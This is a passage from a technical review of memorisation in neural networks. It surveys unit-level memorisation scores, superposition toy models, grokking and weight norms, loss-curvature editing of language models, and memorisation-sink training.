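This is suggestive, but the 100 networks shared a random seed, so unit 41 may have responded to the letter from the start. Training a network with the same seed but without the letter would test this. The researchers also did not remove unit 41, so they did not show that any answer relied on it.

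*Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024) introduced UnitMem, a score for each unit. It uses the class selectivity formula, (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest), but compares single images instead of classes. μ_max is the unit's activation for the training image that activates it most, averaged over altered versions of that image, and μ_rest is its mean activation over the other images. A unit that responds to only one image scores 1.

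The study focused on self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, often by giving altered versions of the same image similar representations. Most units in these networks were more selective for single images than for classes, whereas in the later layers of a network trained with labels, most were more selective for classes. High-scoring units appeared throughout the self-supervised networks, including in the first layer.

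A unit can have a high score without having memorised an image. Suppose a unit's activations follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones. Among 5,000 images, the largest activation will typically be about nine times the mean, which gives a score of about 0.8 even if the network never trained on any of them. Averaging over altered versions may reduce this effect, but a comparison with new images would be a better check.

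Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that the score tracks memorisation. Fine-tuning a unit on one image raised its score, and the images that produced the highest scores also ranked high on a separate leave-one-out measure. Average scores fell under differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one example. But some units still scored high, perhaps because they respond to rare features without having memorised a particular image.

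Removing the top-scoring 10% of units in each layer reduced the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-10 from 70.4% to 53.0%. Removing the same number at random reduced it to 58.1%, and removing the lowest-scoring units reduced it to 62.6%. The high-scoring units were therefore more useful than average for classifying images in general.

Later studies applied the score to other models. *Captured by Captions* (2025) reports that in CLIP, which matches images with text, the highest-scoring units are mainly in lower layers early in training and in later layers afterwards. Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, tested whether image generators rely on such units to reproduce training images. In one model, they could extract 672 training images at first, but only 110 after halving the weights of the top-scoring 10% of the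 neurons they examined, with a small loss of image quality. In another, changing the top 5% reduced the number from 75 to 26, but image quality fell much more.

### Rare examples and pruning

Even if memorised examples depend on units that other examples hardly use, removing those units may lower test accuracy, because training on memorised examples can improve it. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Training without these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for leaving out the same number of random images.

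They then looked for pairs in which one memorised training image made a large difference to one test image of the same class. On CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 such pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall test accuracy fell by 2.5 points, and these 888 images accounted for nearly all of that fall.

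The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which reflects how the dataset was collected. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of these showed similar-looking objects from different series. This supports Feldman's argument that a network has to memorise rare examples to do well on the rare cases they represent.

Pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller, also seems to affect unusual images most. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. They compared these networks' most common answer for each test image with that of 30 unpruned networks. Removing 90% of the weights lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but changed the most common answer for 5,136 of the 50,000 test images.

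These images were hard even for the unpruned networks, which got about 40% of them right. In one study, 85 participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. The affected images were also more likely to show several objects or to require a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab.

Some of the changed answers are probably chance differences between groups of networks. Storing the weights at lower precision left accuracy almost the same (76.65%) but changed the most common answer for 2,019 images. Subtracting these leaves an excess closer to 3,000 than to 5,000 at 90% pruning. Hooker and colleagues also removed weights during training, and tested the networks on images they had not trained on. Their results fit the idea that rare cases have fewer spare units, but another possible explanation is that hard images have small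 margins, as mislabelled ones do.

### From one example to the whole task

Even if each memorised example depends on only a few units, the examples together can depend on most of the network. CIFAR-10 with 10% of its labels wrong has 5,000 mislabelled images. If a network has 2,000 units and each mislabelled image depends on five, at most 400 images could have five units that no other mislabelled image depends on. The rest must share units, and an average of 12.5 mislabelled images depend on each unit. Every image can still depend on a different combination, because there are about 270 trillion possible sets of five units.

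If each image's set of units is random, removing all five units for one image takes one unit each from about 62 other mislabelled images, and almost none lose two or more. Changing one memorised answer can therefore do little damage to the others, but removing every unit that helps to memorise something would remove the whole network. The low counts found by Maini and colleagues can therefore be consistent with the finding by Morcos and colleagues that memorising networks lose accuracy sooner when units are removed at random.

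In the MNIST networks that Morcos and colleagues trained with dropout, memorised labels began to disappear well before half the network had been randomly removed. Five interchangeable units per image would not produce this early loss, because nearly all the memorised labels would survive the removal of half the network. If the networks in the unit search also lose labels early, each memorised answer probably either depends on many more units than the search has to remove, or has a small margin. Keeping only a few units and checking whether one memorised label survives would help to distinguish these two explanations.

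## Small networks that switch from storing examples to storing features

Researchers can choose the features in a small synthetic model's data and then check which ones the model has stored, whereas in a trained image network they have to infer what units store by removing them and observing the effect. The best-known of these synthetic models stores whole training examples when it has few of them and true features when it has many. Other small networks make a similar switch during training, but whether they end up relying on fewer units depends partly on how they are trained.

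### How a layer stores more features than it has units

Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. For example, a layer with two units can represent five features whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If each direction has length 1 and only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, then projecting the activation vector onto the five directions gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The 0.31 values are interference, since those features are absent.

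The network can remove the interference by adding a negative constant to each reading and setting negative results to zero. If the directions have a squared length of 1.45 and the constant is −0.45, the readings become 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the other four. This fails when features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, each pushes the other's reading below zero, so both are set to zero. But if each feature occurs in only one input in 1,000, features rarely occur together.

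### Storing examples as polygons

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) asked in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* whether networks also memorise in superposition. Reserving one unit for each memorised example would be wasteful, and examples are well suited to sharing units because the network only receives one at a time.

Their inputs are lists of 10,000 numbers, each of which is a feature. Each feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, so a typical input has about ten non-zero features. The researchers scale every input x to length 1. The model compresses it to two numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

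h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. There are no labels. This model reconstructs its inputs and does not classify them, so it is only an analogy for what happens in a classifier.

When the number of training examples, T, is small, the model stores each example as if it were a feature. The examples' activation vectors form a regular polygon with T corners, while the directions of the 10,000 features look disordered.

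Henighan and colleagues measure how much of the layer an example occupies with its dimensionality,

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²,

where hᵢ is the activation vector of example i, ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the training examples, including i. An example at right angles to all the others scores 1, because it has a whole dimension to itself. On a regular polygon with vectors of length 1, the terms in the sum are squared cosines of evenly spaced angles. These average ½, so the sum is T/2 and each example scores 2/T. With m hidden units, the corresponding value is m/T. Ten examples in two dimensions therefore get a fifth of a dimension each, and the measured values for small training sets matched this formula.

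Two units can store many examples as the corners of a polygon because the examples hardly overlap. Two inputs with ten non-zero features each, out of 10,000, share a feature about 1% of the time. If the examples were exactly orthogonal and the computer had unlimited precision, two units could store any number of them. Storing more examples requires larger weights, however, because separating neighbouring corners takes a squared length of 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)), where T is the number of examples. This is 1.45 for five examples and about 507 for 100.

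### From polygons to a pentagon

With about 5,000 examples or more, the pattern reverses. The model represents five of the 10,000 features as directions that form a pentagon, and largely ignores the rest. Individual examples no longer have their own directions, so the number of stored directions falls from T to five. Counting units would not reveal this change, because the model uses both of its units before and after.

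The model generalises only slightly. Every input has length 1, so a model that always output zeros would have a loss of 1. Five features account for 0.05% of the squared length on average, so reconstructing them perfectly would lower the loss only to 0.9995. Still, Chris Olah, one of the researchers, points out in the online discussion *Paper: Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that this is the only solution that does better than random on new inputs.

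A commenter there objected that storing examples may not count as memorising. With 100 examples, a description that uses 100 features is simpler than one that uses 10,000 and fits the data equally well, so nothing in the training set shows that the 10,000 features are the true ones. Olah accepted that the better hypothesis depends on what natural data are like, but he expects real data to contain many very sparse features. The objection is a good reason not to assume that a short description of a small training set is a general rule.

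Between about 700 and 5,000 examples, neither the examples nor the features have much dimensionality, and the test loss peaks at about 1.01, slightly worse than if the model output only zeros. This is an example of data double descent, in which more training data make test loss worse before making it better. Henighan and colleagues averaged over four training sets of each size to check that the peak was not due to chance. They also found the peak in models with more hidden units. In models with four hidden units, longer training made the peak larger, and raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 1 removed it.

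The disorder in the middle turned out to be mostly a failure of training. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan tried a range of learning rates and report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) that a memorising solution has the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. From about 1,000 examples upwards, this solution gradually shifts from storing individual examples to storing clusters of examples that share features, a middle ground between examples and features. The original models switched to features long before that became the better way to fit the training data, so training loss alone does not explain when they switched.

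### Replications and the number of times a feature must appear

Two outside researchers repeated the experiment, and Henighan and colleagues published their comments with the paper. Adam Jermyn found the same three stages, but at different sizes:

| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Polygons of examples break down at | about 700 examples | about 100 |
| Features take over at | about 5,000 examples | about 20,000 |
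| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, each ten times as likely to be present, and found the peak with a tenth as many examples. The peak also appeared with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU between the layers. The switch therefore seems robust, though the exact number of examples at which it happens seems to vary with the setup.

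Jermyn then tested what determines when models switch from storing examples to storing features. Changing the weight decay made no difference, although stronger weight decay should have brought the switch forward if it limited how many examples the model could store. Models learned features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set, which takes 10,000 examples if each feature occurs in one example in 1,000. This makes sense because a model needs to see a feature in several combinations to separate it from the features that appear with it. The ten-appearance threshold was less accurate for models with more hidden units.

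A model can store features and examples at the same time. Jermyn trained a model on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The model stored four ordinary features and, in place of a fifth, the repeated example. When more than five examples were repeated, the model stored five of them and no features.

A rough calculation gives the number of repeats a network should need before it memorises an example. In a set of T examples with N features, each present with probability p, learning one feature helps on about Tp examples. Memorising an example that appears R times helps with about Np features each time it appears. Memorising is therefore worth more when R exceeds roughly T/N, which is 3 here. In Jermyn's models, two or three repeats made no visible difference, but five did. Across more models, the boundary followed R ≈ 0.4T/N for large training sets, while smaller sets took more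 repeats than this formula gives.

### Looking for stored examples in a classifier

Olah tried to detect stored examples in a real classifier, an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 512 units. A memorised digit probably shares some features with other digits, so Olah looked for the direction v in which it stands out most:

Dᵢ* = max over v of (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)².

Statisticians call this quantity leverage. It is at most 1, and the values for all the images add up to the number of active units, so the average here is about 0.01. A few images had almost 100 times the leverage of typical ones, so each had a direction that it barely shared with other images. Most of these images were odd-looking digits, and Olah suggested that the network had memorised them as special cases.

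Hobbhahn's follow-up, *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension*, weakens this interpretation. Images had similar scores, and ranked in a similar order, in a trained network and in one with random parameters. An untrained network cannot have memorised anything, so a high score mainly shows that an image is unusual. The training images that the network misclassified were also spread about evenly across the range of scores, although Hobbhahn had expected them to cluster at the low end.

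### One unit for each memorised example

If a network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, it can give each example its own unit instead of a corner of a polygon. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a denoising autoencoder, which is again not a classifier. It receives an input with random noise added and is trained to output the clean version. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are built from such denoisers.

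The network computes W₂ · ReLU(W₁ᵀx). Suppose it has p hidden units and n training examples, with p at least n, and that every pair of examples has a negative dot product. If weight decay is weak enough, the training loss has a local minimum at which W₁ and W₂ both equal

(r₁x₁, r₂x₂, …, rₙxₙ, 0, …, 0).

Each of the first n units stores one training example, scaled by a number rᵢ, and the rest do nothing. When an input is close to xᵢ, unit i has a large activation, while every other unit computes a negative dot product, which ReLU sets to zero. The code is therefore nearly one-hot, and the output is a slightly shrunken copy of the stored example. With examples of length 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and no weight decay, r² = 1/(1 + 0.04), so the copy has about 96% of the example's length.

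The network generalises when it has far fewer units than examples and the examples form well-separated clusters. The training loss then has a local minimum at which each cluster has its own group of units, which captures the cluster's main directions of variation. An input activates several units in its cluster's group, a pattern Zhang, Li and colleagues call a balanced code. If the training set contains both duplicated images and well-sampled clusters, one network can both memorise and generalise, storing each duplicated image in its own unit. Jermyn found similar behaviour with repeated examples.

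A concentrated code can therefore be a sign of memorisation, because a unit that stores one whole example responds strongly to that example and hardly at all to others. But the theorem requires vectors that all have negative dot products with each other, and a space of d dimensions can hold at most d + 1 of these, though Zhang, Li and colleagues find similar solutions when the condition fails. They prove that the one-hot solution exists but do not prove that training reaches it. Other solutions split an example across several units, and the argument that standard optimisers favour the sparse version rests partly on experiments. When the researchers trained the network on five photographs of faces, the weights contained those five faces, but when they used 10,000 photographs, the weights contained general patterns of variation.

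Henighan and colleagues' model memorises without giving any example its own unit, because it has far fewer units than training examples. Conversely, a concentrated code doesn't always mean memorisation, since a classifier with a single unit for aeroplanes would give every aeroplane a one-hot code. To distinguish a unit that stores one example from a unit that represents a whole class, a researcher has to check how many other inputs activate it, as studies of units tied to single images try to do.

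The signal works well for image generators. Zhang, Li and colleagues measure concentration by the standard deviation of a layer's activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this separated 500 memorised images from 500 others with an AUC of 0.987, and in two other generators the AUC was 0.995 and 0.998. However, the standard deviation also doubles if every activation doubles, even though the code's concentration is unchanged. Some of the detector's success could therefore come from memorised images producing larger activations overall.

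### A small subnetwork takes over from a large one

Some classifiers fit their training set early but generalise only after much more training on the same examples. Researchers call this grokking, and it lets them compare a memorising solution with a general one in the same network.

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a small network on sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the numbers at three fixed positions, which the network has to learn. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and was trained on 1,000 examples with weight decay. Training accuracy reached 100% while test accuracy was still near the 50% expected from guessing. Much later, test accuracy jumped to 100%.

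Merrill and colleagues counted the units in use by removing units in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first, and finding the fewest remaining units that kept every prediction unchanged. This count fell by orders of magnitude when the network began to generalise. The final networks used six units in three runs and eight in the other two. Giving each combination of the three relevant inputs its own unit takes eight units (2³ = 8), and Merrill and colleagues also construct a solution with six. A solution with four units exists, but none of the runs reached it.

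The units that formed the small subnetwork had ordinary weights until shortly before the jump, when their weights grew rapidly and those of the other units shrank. After the jump, the small subnetwork alone reproduced the full network's predictions, while the remaining units matched them less and less closely. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one.

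The count before the jump probably overstates how many units memorising takes. It requires every prediction to stay the same, so if a few memorised examples have small margins, removing almost any unit could change the prediction for one of them. Merrill and colleagues also warn that the early network is "not exactly memorizing". Their evidence is a transformer trained on modular addition. Before it generalised fully, it could already answer a + b if it had seen b + a in training.

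Later work on sparse parity also links generalisation to small subnetworks. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports an average activation sparsity of 0.88 in its fifteen best configurations and 0.58 in its fifteen worst. The best ones relied on a mechanism that selects which connections stay active, so some of that sparsity was built in.

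### Why the general solution wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the switch to weight decay. They call a solution efficient if it produces large class scores from small parameters. The network learns the memorising solution first because it is quicker to learn. But if the general solution is more efficient, the network can then lower its total loss by strengthening the general solution and weakening the memorising one. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* finds that generalisation is delayed only in models that memorise faster than they generalise.

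As the training set grows, memorising the extra labels should take larger weights, while a rule that already works should need no change. Varma and colleagues tested this with small transformers on addition modulo 113. The parameter norm (the overall size of the weights) needed for a given class score rose with the number of examples in networks trained on random labels, but stayed flat in networks that had learned the rule. Results varied widely between runs, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm for the same score than some networks that had learned the rule.

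If memorising is cheaper for small sets and the rule is cheaper for large ones, the two must be equally efficient at some critical size. Varma and colleagues predicted two new effects from this:

- A network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on a subset below the critical size. Test accuracy did fall from 100% to nearly zero, at a size that did not depend on the strength of weight decay.
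- Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both solutions. At least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling test accuracy.

These successful predictions are good evidence for the theory, at least for networks trained with weight decay. The theory's main gap, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that it doesn't explain why networks can also grok without weight decay.

Recent tests support the idea that the norm plays a role, but not that it must fall. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that in all 14 runs with a clear delay, the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it had first memorised. The median ratio of the later norm to the earlier one was 0.42. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all ten runs grokked at each weight decay setting from 0.1 to 1, but none did at 0.01 or below, or at 5.

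Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, intervened directly. They first measured the norm at which a network normally groks on addition modulo 59, then held the norm at a fixed multiple of that value during training:

| Norm held at | Median steps until generalisation |
|---|---|
| 0.85 times the usual value | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
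| 1.30 | 27,925 |

A high norm therefore delays generalisation without preventing it. An experiment stopped at 20,000 steps would have shown no grokking in the last row. The delay did not fully replicate on sparse parity, and normalisation layers changed the effect.

*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) presents stronger counter-evidence. Its transformers generalised without weight decay while their norms rose, using only 20% of the possible examples, which is below the usual critical size. But these networks also learned to match the outputs of a teacher network that had already grokked a related task. The teacher supplies information that the labels do not, so the usual critical size may not apply. The networks could also have become more efficient despite their rising norms, if their class scores rose faster. The experiment still shows that grokking doesn't require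 a shrinking norm.

Other studies link generalisation to a network's structure rather than the size of its weights. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) extracts a sparse subnetwork from a network that has generalised and retrains it from its original starting weights. The subnetwork generalised much faster than dense networks with the same initial weight norm. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that a fall in the entropy of the network's representations, rather than a change in norm, immediately precedes generalisation.

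### The same rule on few units or many

Efficiency does not explain why the general solution should use few units. If a ReLU unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight u is replaced by two copies with weights w/√2 and u/√2, each copy contributes half the original output. The combined output and the total of the squared weights are unchanged, so weight decay does not favour one unit over several copies of it.

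Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, show that the number of units a network uses for the same rule can vary widely. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 and measured the participation ratio of the outgoing weights in a hidden layer of 256 units. With ordinary training, the ratio was about 255 units when the network first fitted its training set and had fallen to between 151 and 172 by the time test accuracy reached 95%. Merrill and colleagues saw a similar but much larger change.

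The units drop out because of how the optimiser combines two forces. The gradient of the loss keeps a unit in use, while weight decay shrinks it. A unit with a small gradient loses out and ends up with almost no influence. Sager and colleagues changed this by rescaling the gradients of all the units to the same size at every step, without changing their directions. The network still learned the same method for adding numbers, but spread it over nearly the whole layer:

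| | Ordinary training | Equalised gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of units, out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Area under the curve, random removal | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Area under the curve, largest weights removed first | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Share of units removable, smallest weights first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |

Outgoing weights measure reliance only indirectly, but removing units one at a time gave a similar result. The participation ratio of the effects on the correct class's score rose from about 108 units to 205. Equalising the gradients also spread the solution over more units on sparse parity, so the six to eight units that Merrill and colleagues found may partly reflect their training method.

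A network can therefore become sparser as it generalises, even though generalising does not require sparsity. The ablation curves also show that the area under the curve can be misleading when comparing networks trained in different ways. The network with slightly lower test accuracy was more robust to losing random units, even though both networks had learned the same rule.

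## Memorised text in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens, so at each position in a text it chooses among tens of thousands of classes. To recite a passage, it must predict many tokens in a row correctly, and most of these tokens also fit ordinary grammar and meaning. A network that memorises a false label learns a single answer, which contradicts what it has learned from other examples.

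Researchers usually test recitation by giving the model the start of a training passage and letting it continue with its highest-scoring token each time. The passage counts as memorised if the next 32 or so tokens match exactly. Because every token must match, a fairly small loss of accuracy per token can greatly reduce recitation. For example, if an edit to the model leaves each token right with probability 0.93, independently of the others, a 48-token continuation is entirely right with probability 0.93⁴⁸, or about 3%.

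### Loss curvature

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. Near a minimum, a step of size s in some direction raises the loss by about ½cs², where c is the curvature in that direction. (A direction here is a way of changing the weights, not a combination of units.) Earlier studies had found high curvature at memorised examples, because a small change to the weights is enough to erase the memorisation. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, argue that when curvature is averaged over many examples, memorisation is associated with low curvature instead.

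Suppose 10,000 training passages all depend on one shared direction, which has a curvature of 1 for each passage. Each passage also has a private direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the others. For any single passage, the private direction is 100 times as sharp as the shared one. Averaged over all the passages, the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, but each private direction has a curvature of 100/10,000 = 0.01, making it 100 times as flat as the shared one. Merullo and colleagues say the private directions largely cancel out, but the curvature they measure is never negative, so it is more accurate to say that averaging dilutes the private directions.

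To find the flat directions, they record the activations a that enter a weight matrix W and the gradients g of the loss with respect to its outputs. Let A be the average of aaᵀ, with eigenvectors vⱼ and eigenvalues μⱼ, and let G be the average of ggᵀ, with eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. The matrix is then a sum of simple components,

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

Each component responds to one direction in the input and adds to one direction in the output. The K-FAC estimate of its curvature is λᵢμⱼ. Merullo and colleagues keep enough of the highest-curvature components to account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

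The ranking depends on how much the model uses a component on typical text. μⱼ is the mean squared activation along the input direction, and λᵢ is the mean squared gradient along the output direction. A component used for a general rule will therefore also rank low if the rule applies to few texts.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that an image generator's average loss curvature over its training images rises as the model memorises. Curvature here is measured by changing the image instead of the weights. However, the curvature of a single image does not predict how often the model copies it.

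### Removing the flat components

Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens, then edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 (of 32), keeping 60% of the total curvature.

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting web text (48 tokens) | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations (8 tokens) | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
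| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| The same trivia with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

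The two trivia rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same kind of question and differ only in the source of the answer. The effect also varied by type of fact. Accuracy on company chief executives, who rarely appear in texts, fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed.

The gap between recitation and factual recall is probably smaller than it appears in the table. A quotation needs eight correct tokens in a row, so if each token were equally likely to stay correct, 16% for whole quotations would mean about 80% per token, which is within the range for facts.

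The damage to arithmetic was quite specific. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that it may calculate with precise components that are rarely used for other text. Their method can't distinguish between these explanations, because both kinds of component would be flat on average. Flatness is therefore better evidence that a component is specialised than that it stores training examples.

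Curvature may not be essential to the result on text either. Deleting the components with the smallest singular values, a standard way to compress a matrix without using any data, left 3.0% of the web passages and 17.5% of the quotations memorised, at a similar perplexity. A method trained to erase known memorised passages left 6.0% of the web passages memorised, but 60.0% of the quotations, which it had not been trained on.

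Curvature-based editing had a clearer advantage in an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised, then edited its first and last MLP layers. The share of randomised labels the model reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share of those images it labelled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Deleting small singular values removed as many false labels, but it recovered only 58.9% of the true ones and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%.

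### Confining memorisation to chosen neurons

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tested how well researchers can remove memorised text after ordinary training. They trained a small language model on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each. In a comparison set, the repeated items also contained strings of random tokens. Removing the neurons that seemed responsible for memorising damaged the model's general ability more when the memorised text was an ordinary story. The random strings were easier to remove, probably because the model uses little of its general knowledge of language to produce them.

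One remedy is to choose in advance which neurons will store memorised text. Ghosal and colleagues divided the neurons in each MLP layer into memorisation neurons and general neurons, then masked the gradients so that repeated stories could change only the first group and all other stories only the second. This made the model worse at predicting new stories, even with every neuron switched on, because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories.

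Removing the memorisation neurons then made the model even worse, and the damage grew as training went on. A neuron whose gradient is masked stops learning but still contributes to the output. Suppose the right score for some token is 10 and the memorisation neurons already contribute 3. The general neurons then learn to supply 7, so removing the memorisation neurons leaves the total at 7, which is too low. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation and prove that it occurs in a simplified linear network.

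The memorisation-sink method adapts example-tied dropout to text. In the main experiment, 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer are shared, meaning they are on for every story. The other 30% are "sinks", and each story's identifier switches on a fixed 30% of them, or 9% of the layer. Every neuron that is on learns in the usual way, so the shared neurons can learn from repeated stories too.

Memorised text should accumulate in the sink neurons because other stories interfere with them less than with the shared neurons. In ordinary training, a model partly forgets a repeated story between appearances, then relearns it. A sink neuron is off for about 70% of other stories, so it keeps more of what it stored. The loss on a repeated story then stays low, which leaves less for the shared neurons to learn from it. The shared neurons also work alongside many different combinations of sink neurons,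 so they cannot depend on any one of them.

With the sinks removed, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repetitions. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero, as in the ordinary model, to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. The shared neurons had therefore still stored some information about these stories. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, removing the sinks closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories.

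The method still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%. It also failed when each story used 70% of the sinks, which would expose every sink to interference from most other stories. Smaller models lost more of their general ability. Ghosal and colleagues measured loss and left open whether a determined attacker could still extract the text.

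### False answers built on correct ones

In *Reason to Rote*, the study closest to the experiments with corrupted labels, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sums of two four-digit numbers. They replaced 5% of the 40,000 training answers with numbers that were wrong in every digit. A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some false answers. The models learned both the false answers and the rule, and answered new questions with nearly perfect accuracy.

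On the sums with false answers, the addition model first learned to give the correct first digit, although this was never the label in training. It did so almost every time by step 4,000, and began to switch to the false digit after step 5,000. Du and colleagues applied the final readout to earlier layers and found that the correct digit was still present inside the model after the switch. One layer before the end, the readout gave the correct digit for about half of these sums and the false digit for about 10%, roughly the rate expected from guessing. At the last layer, it gave the false digit almost every time. A language model with half a billion parameters, trained from scratch on the same sums, showed the same sequence.

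In the question task, the model works out an intermediate answer, the mentor's name. Du and colleagues removed the directions from which a linear probe could identify the mentor. This made the model less likely to give the memorised false answers, although the effect on new questions was larger. Memorising therefore used the general computation, even though the model could have memorised a false answer without working out the mentor's name.

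Disabling important attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, also tended to harm memorised answers less than correct answers to new questions. Du and colleagues conclude that the model produces each false answer by combining evidence from many tokens and intermediate results, rather than looking it up from a single key. However, a lookup with several copies would also survive the loss of one head, so the test is stronger evidence against a single lookup than against a duplicated one.

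For 3536 + 4028, where the training answer was 6108 instead of 7564, the activation of the most influential neuron fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 after it. The neuron's overall activation pattern across 200,000 other sums stayed much the same but became noisier. The shift is small in that it affects few inputs, but it is large for the memorised sum.

Du and colleagues tested whether such shifts produce the false answers by replacing the activations of whole MLP layers with those from the model before memorisation. Support for the false answers fell sharply in the higher layers, while new sums were hardly affected. False answers in this model therefore depend on exceptions within neurons that also help with ordinary addition. Du and colleagues did not measure how many neurons a single false answer depends on.

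### Neurons and attention patterns that separate recall from generalisation

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) report a cleaner separation between memorisation and generalisation in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*. They trained models to add four numbers, but to give an arbitrary token instead of the sum when the last two numbers were one of ten particular pairs. Swapping the first two numbers leaves the sum unchanged, but it sometimes changed whether the model gave the sum or the arbitrary token. When it did, the researchers compared the model's activations on the two prompts and found clear differences in the deeper layers.

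They then shifted the activations that differed most. In GPT-2, this turned a memorised answer into the correct sum 70% of the time, and a sum into a memorised answer 68% of the time. In a fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2 model, the figures were 92% and 67%. Random shifts never produced either kind of answer, so they seem to have broken the model, which makes them a weak control. Neurons found on the addition task also worked fairly well on a different task, but neurons found on that task mostly failed to work on addition.

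This doesn't contradict *Reason to Rote*. Activations just before the answer can show which answer the model is about to give even if neither answer is stored there. Du and colleagues also found that the false answer took over late. The "neurons" here are coordinates of the state passed from block to block, where features are more likely to overlap than in the MLP. Adding a fixed amount to many of them at once moves the state along one direction in each layer, so the experiment is better evidence for a direction than for separate sets of neurons.

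In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained small image networks on a language model's attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The networks classified each passage as one the model had recalled, one it could have guessed from the prompt, or one it had not memorised. The lowest F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) for any class was 89.0%, compared with 64.7% for an earlier scheme with four classes.

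Lower layers mattered most for identifying guessed passages, and the last layers for recalled ones. Guessed passages often contain repetition, which leaves visible diagonal lines in the attention weights, so the classifier may partly be detecting repetition. Dentan and colleagues did not disable any layers, so their results show in which layers the kinds of passage look different, but not which layers the model needs for recitation.

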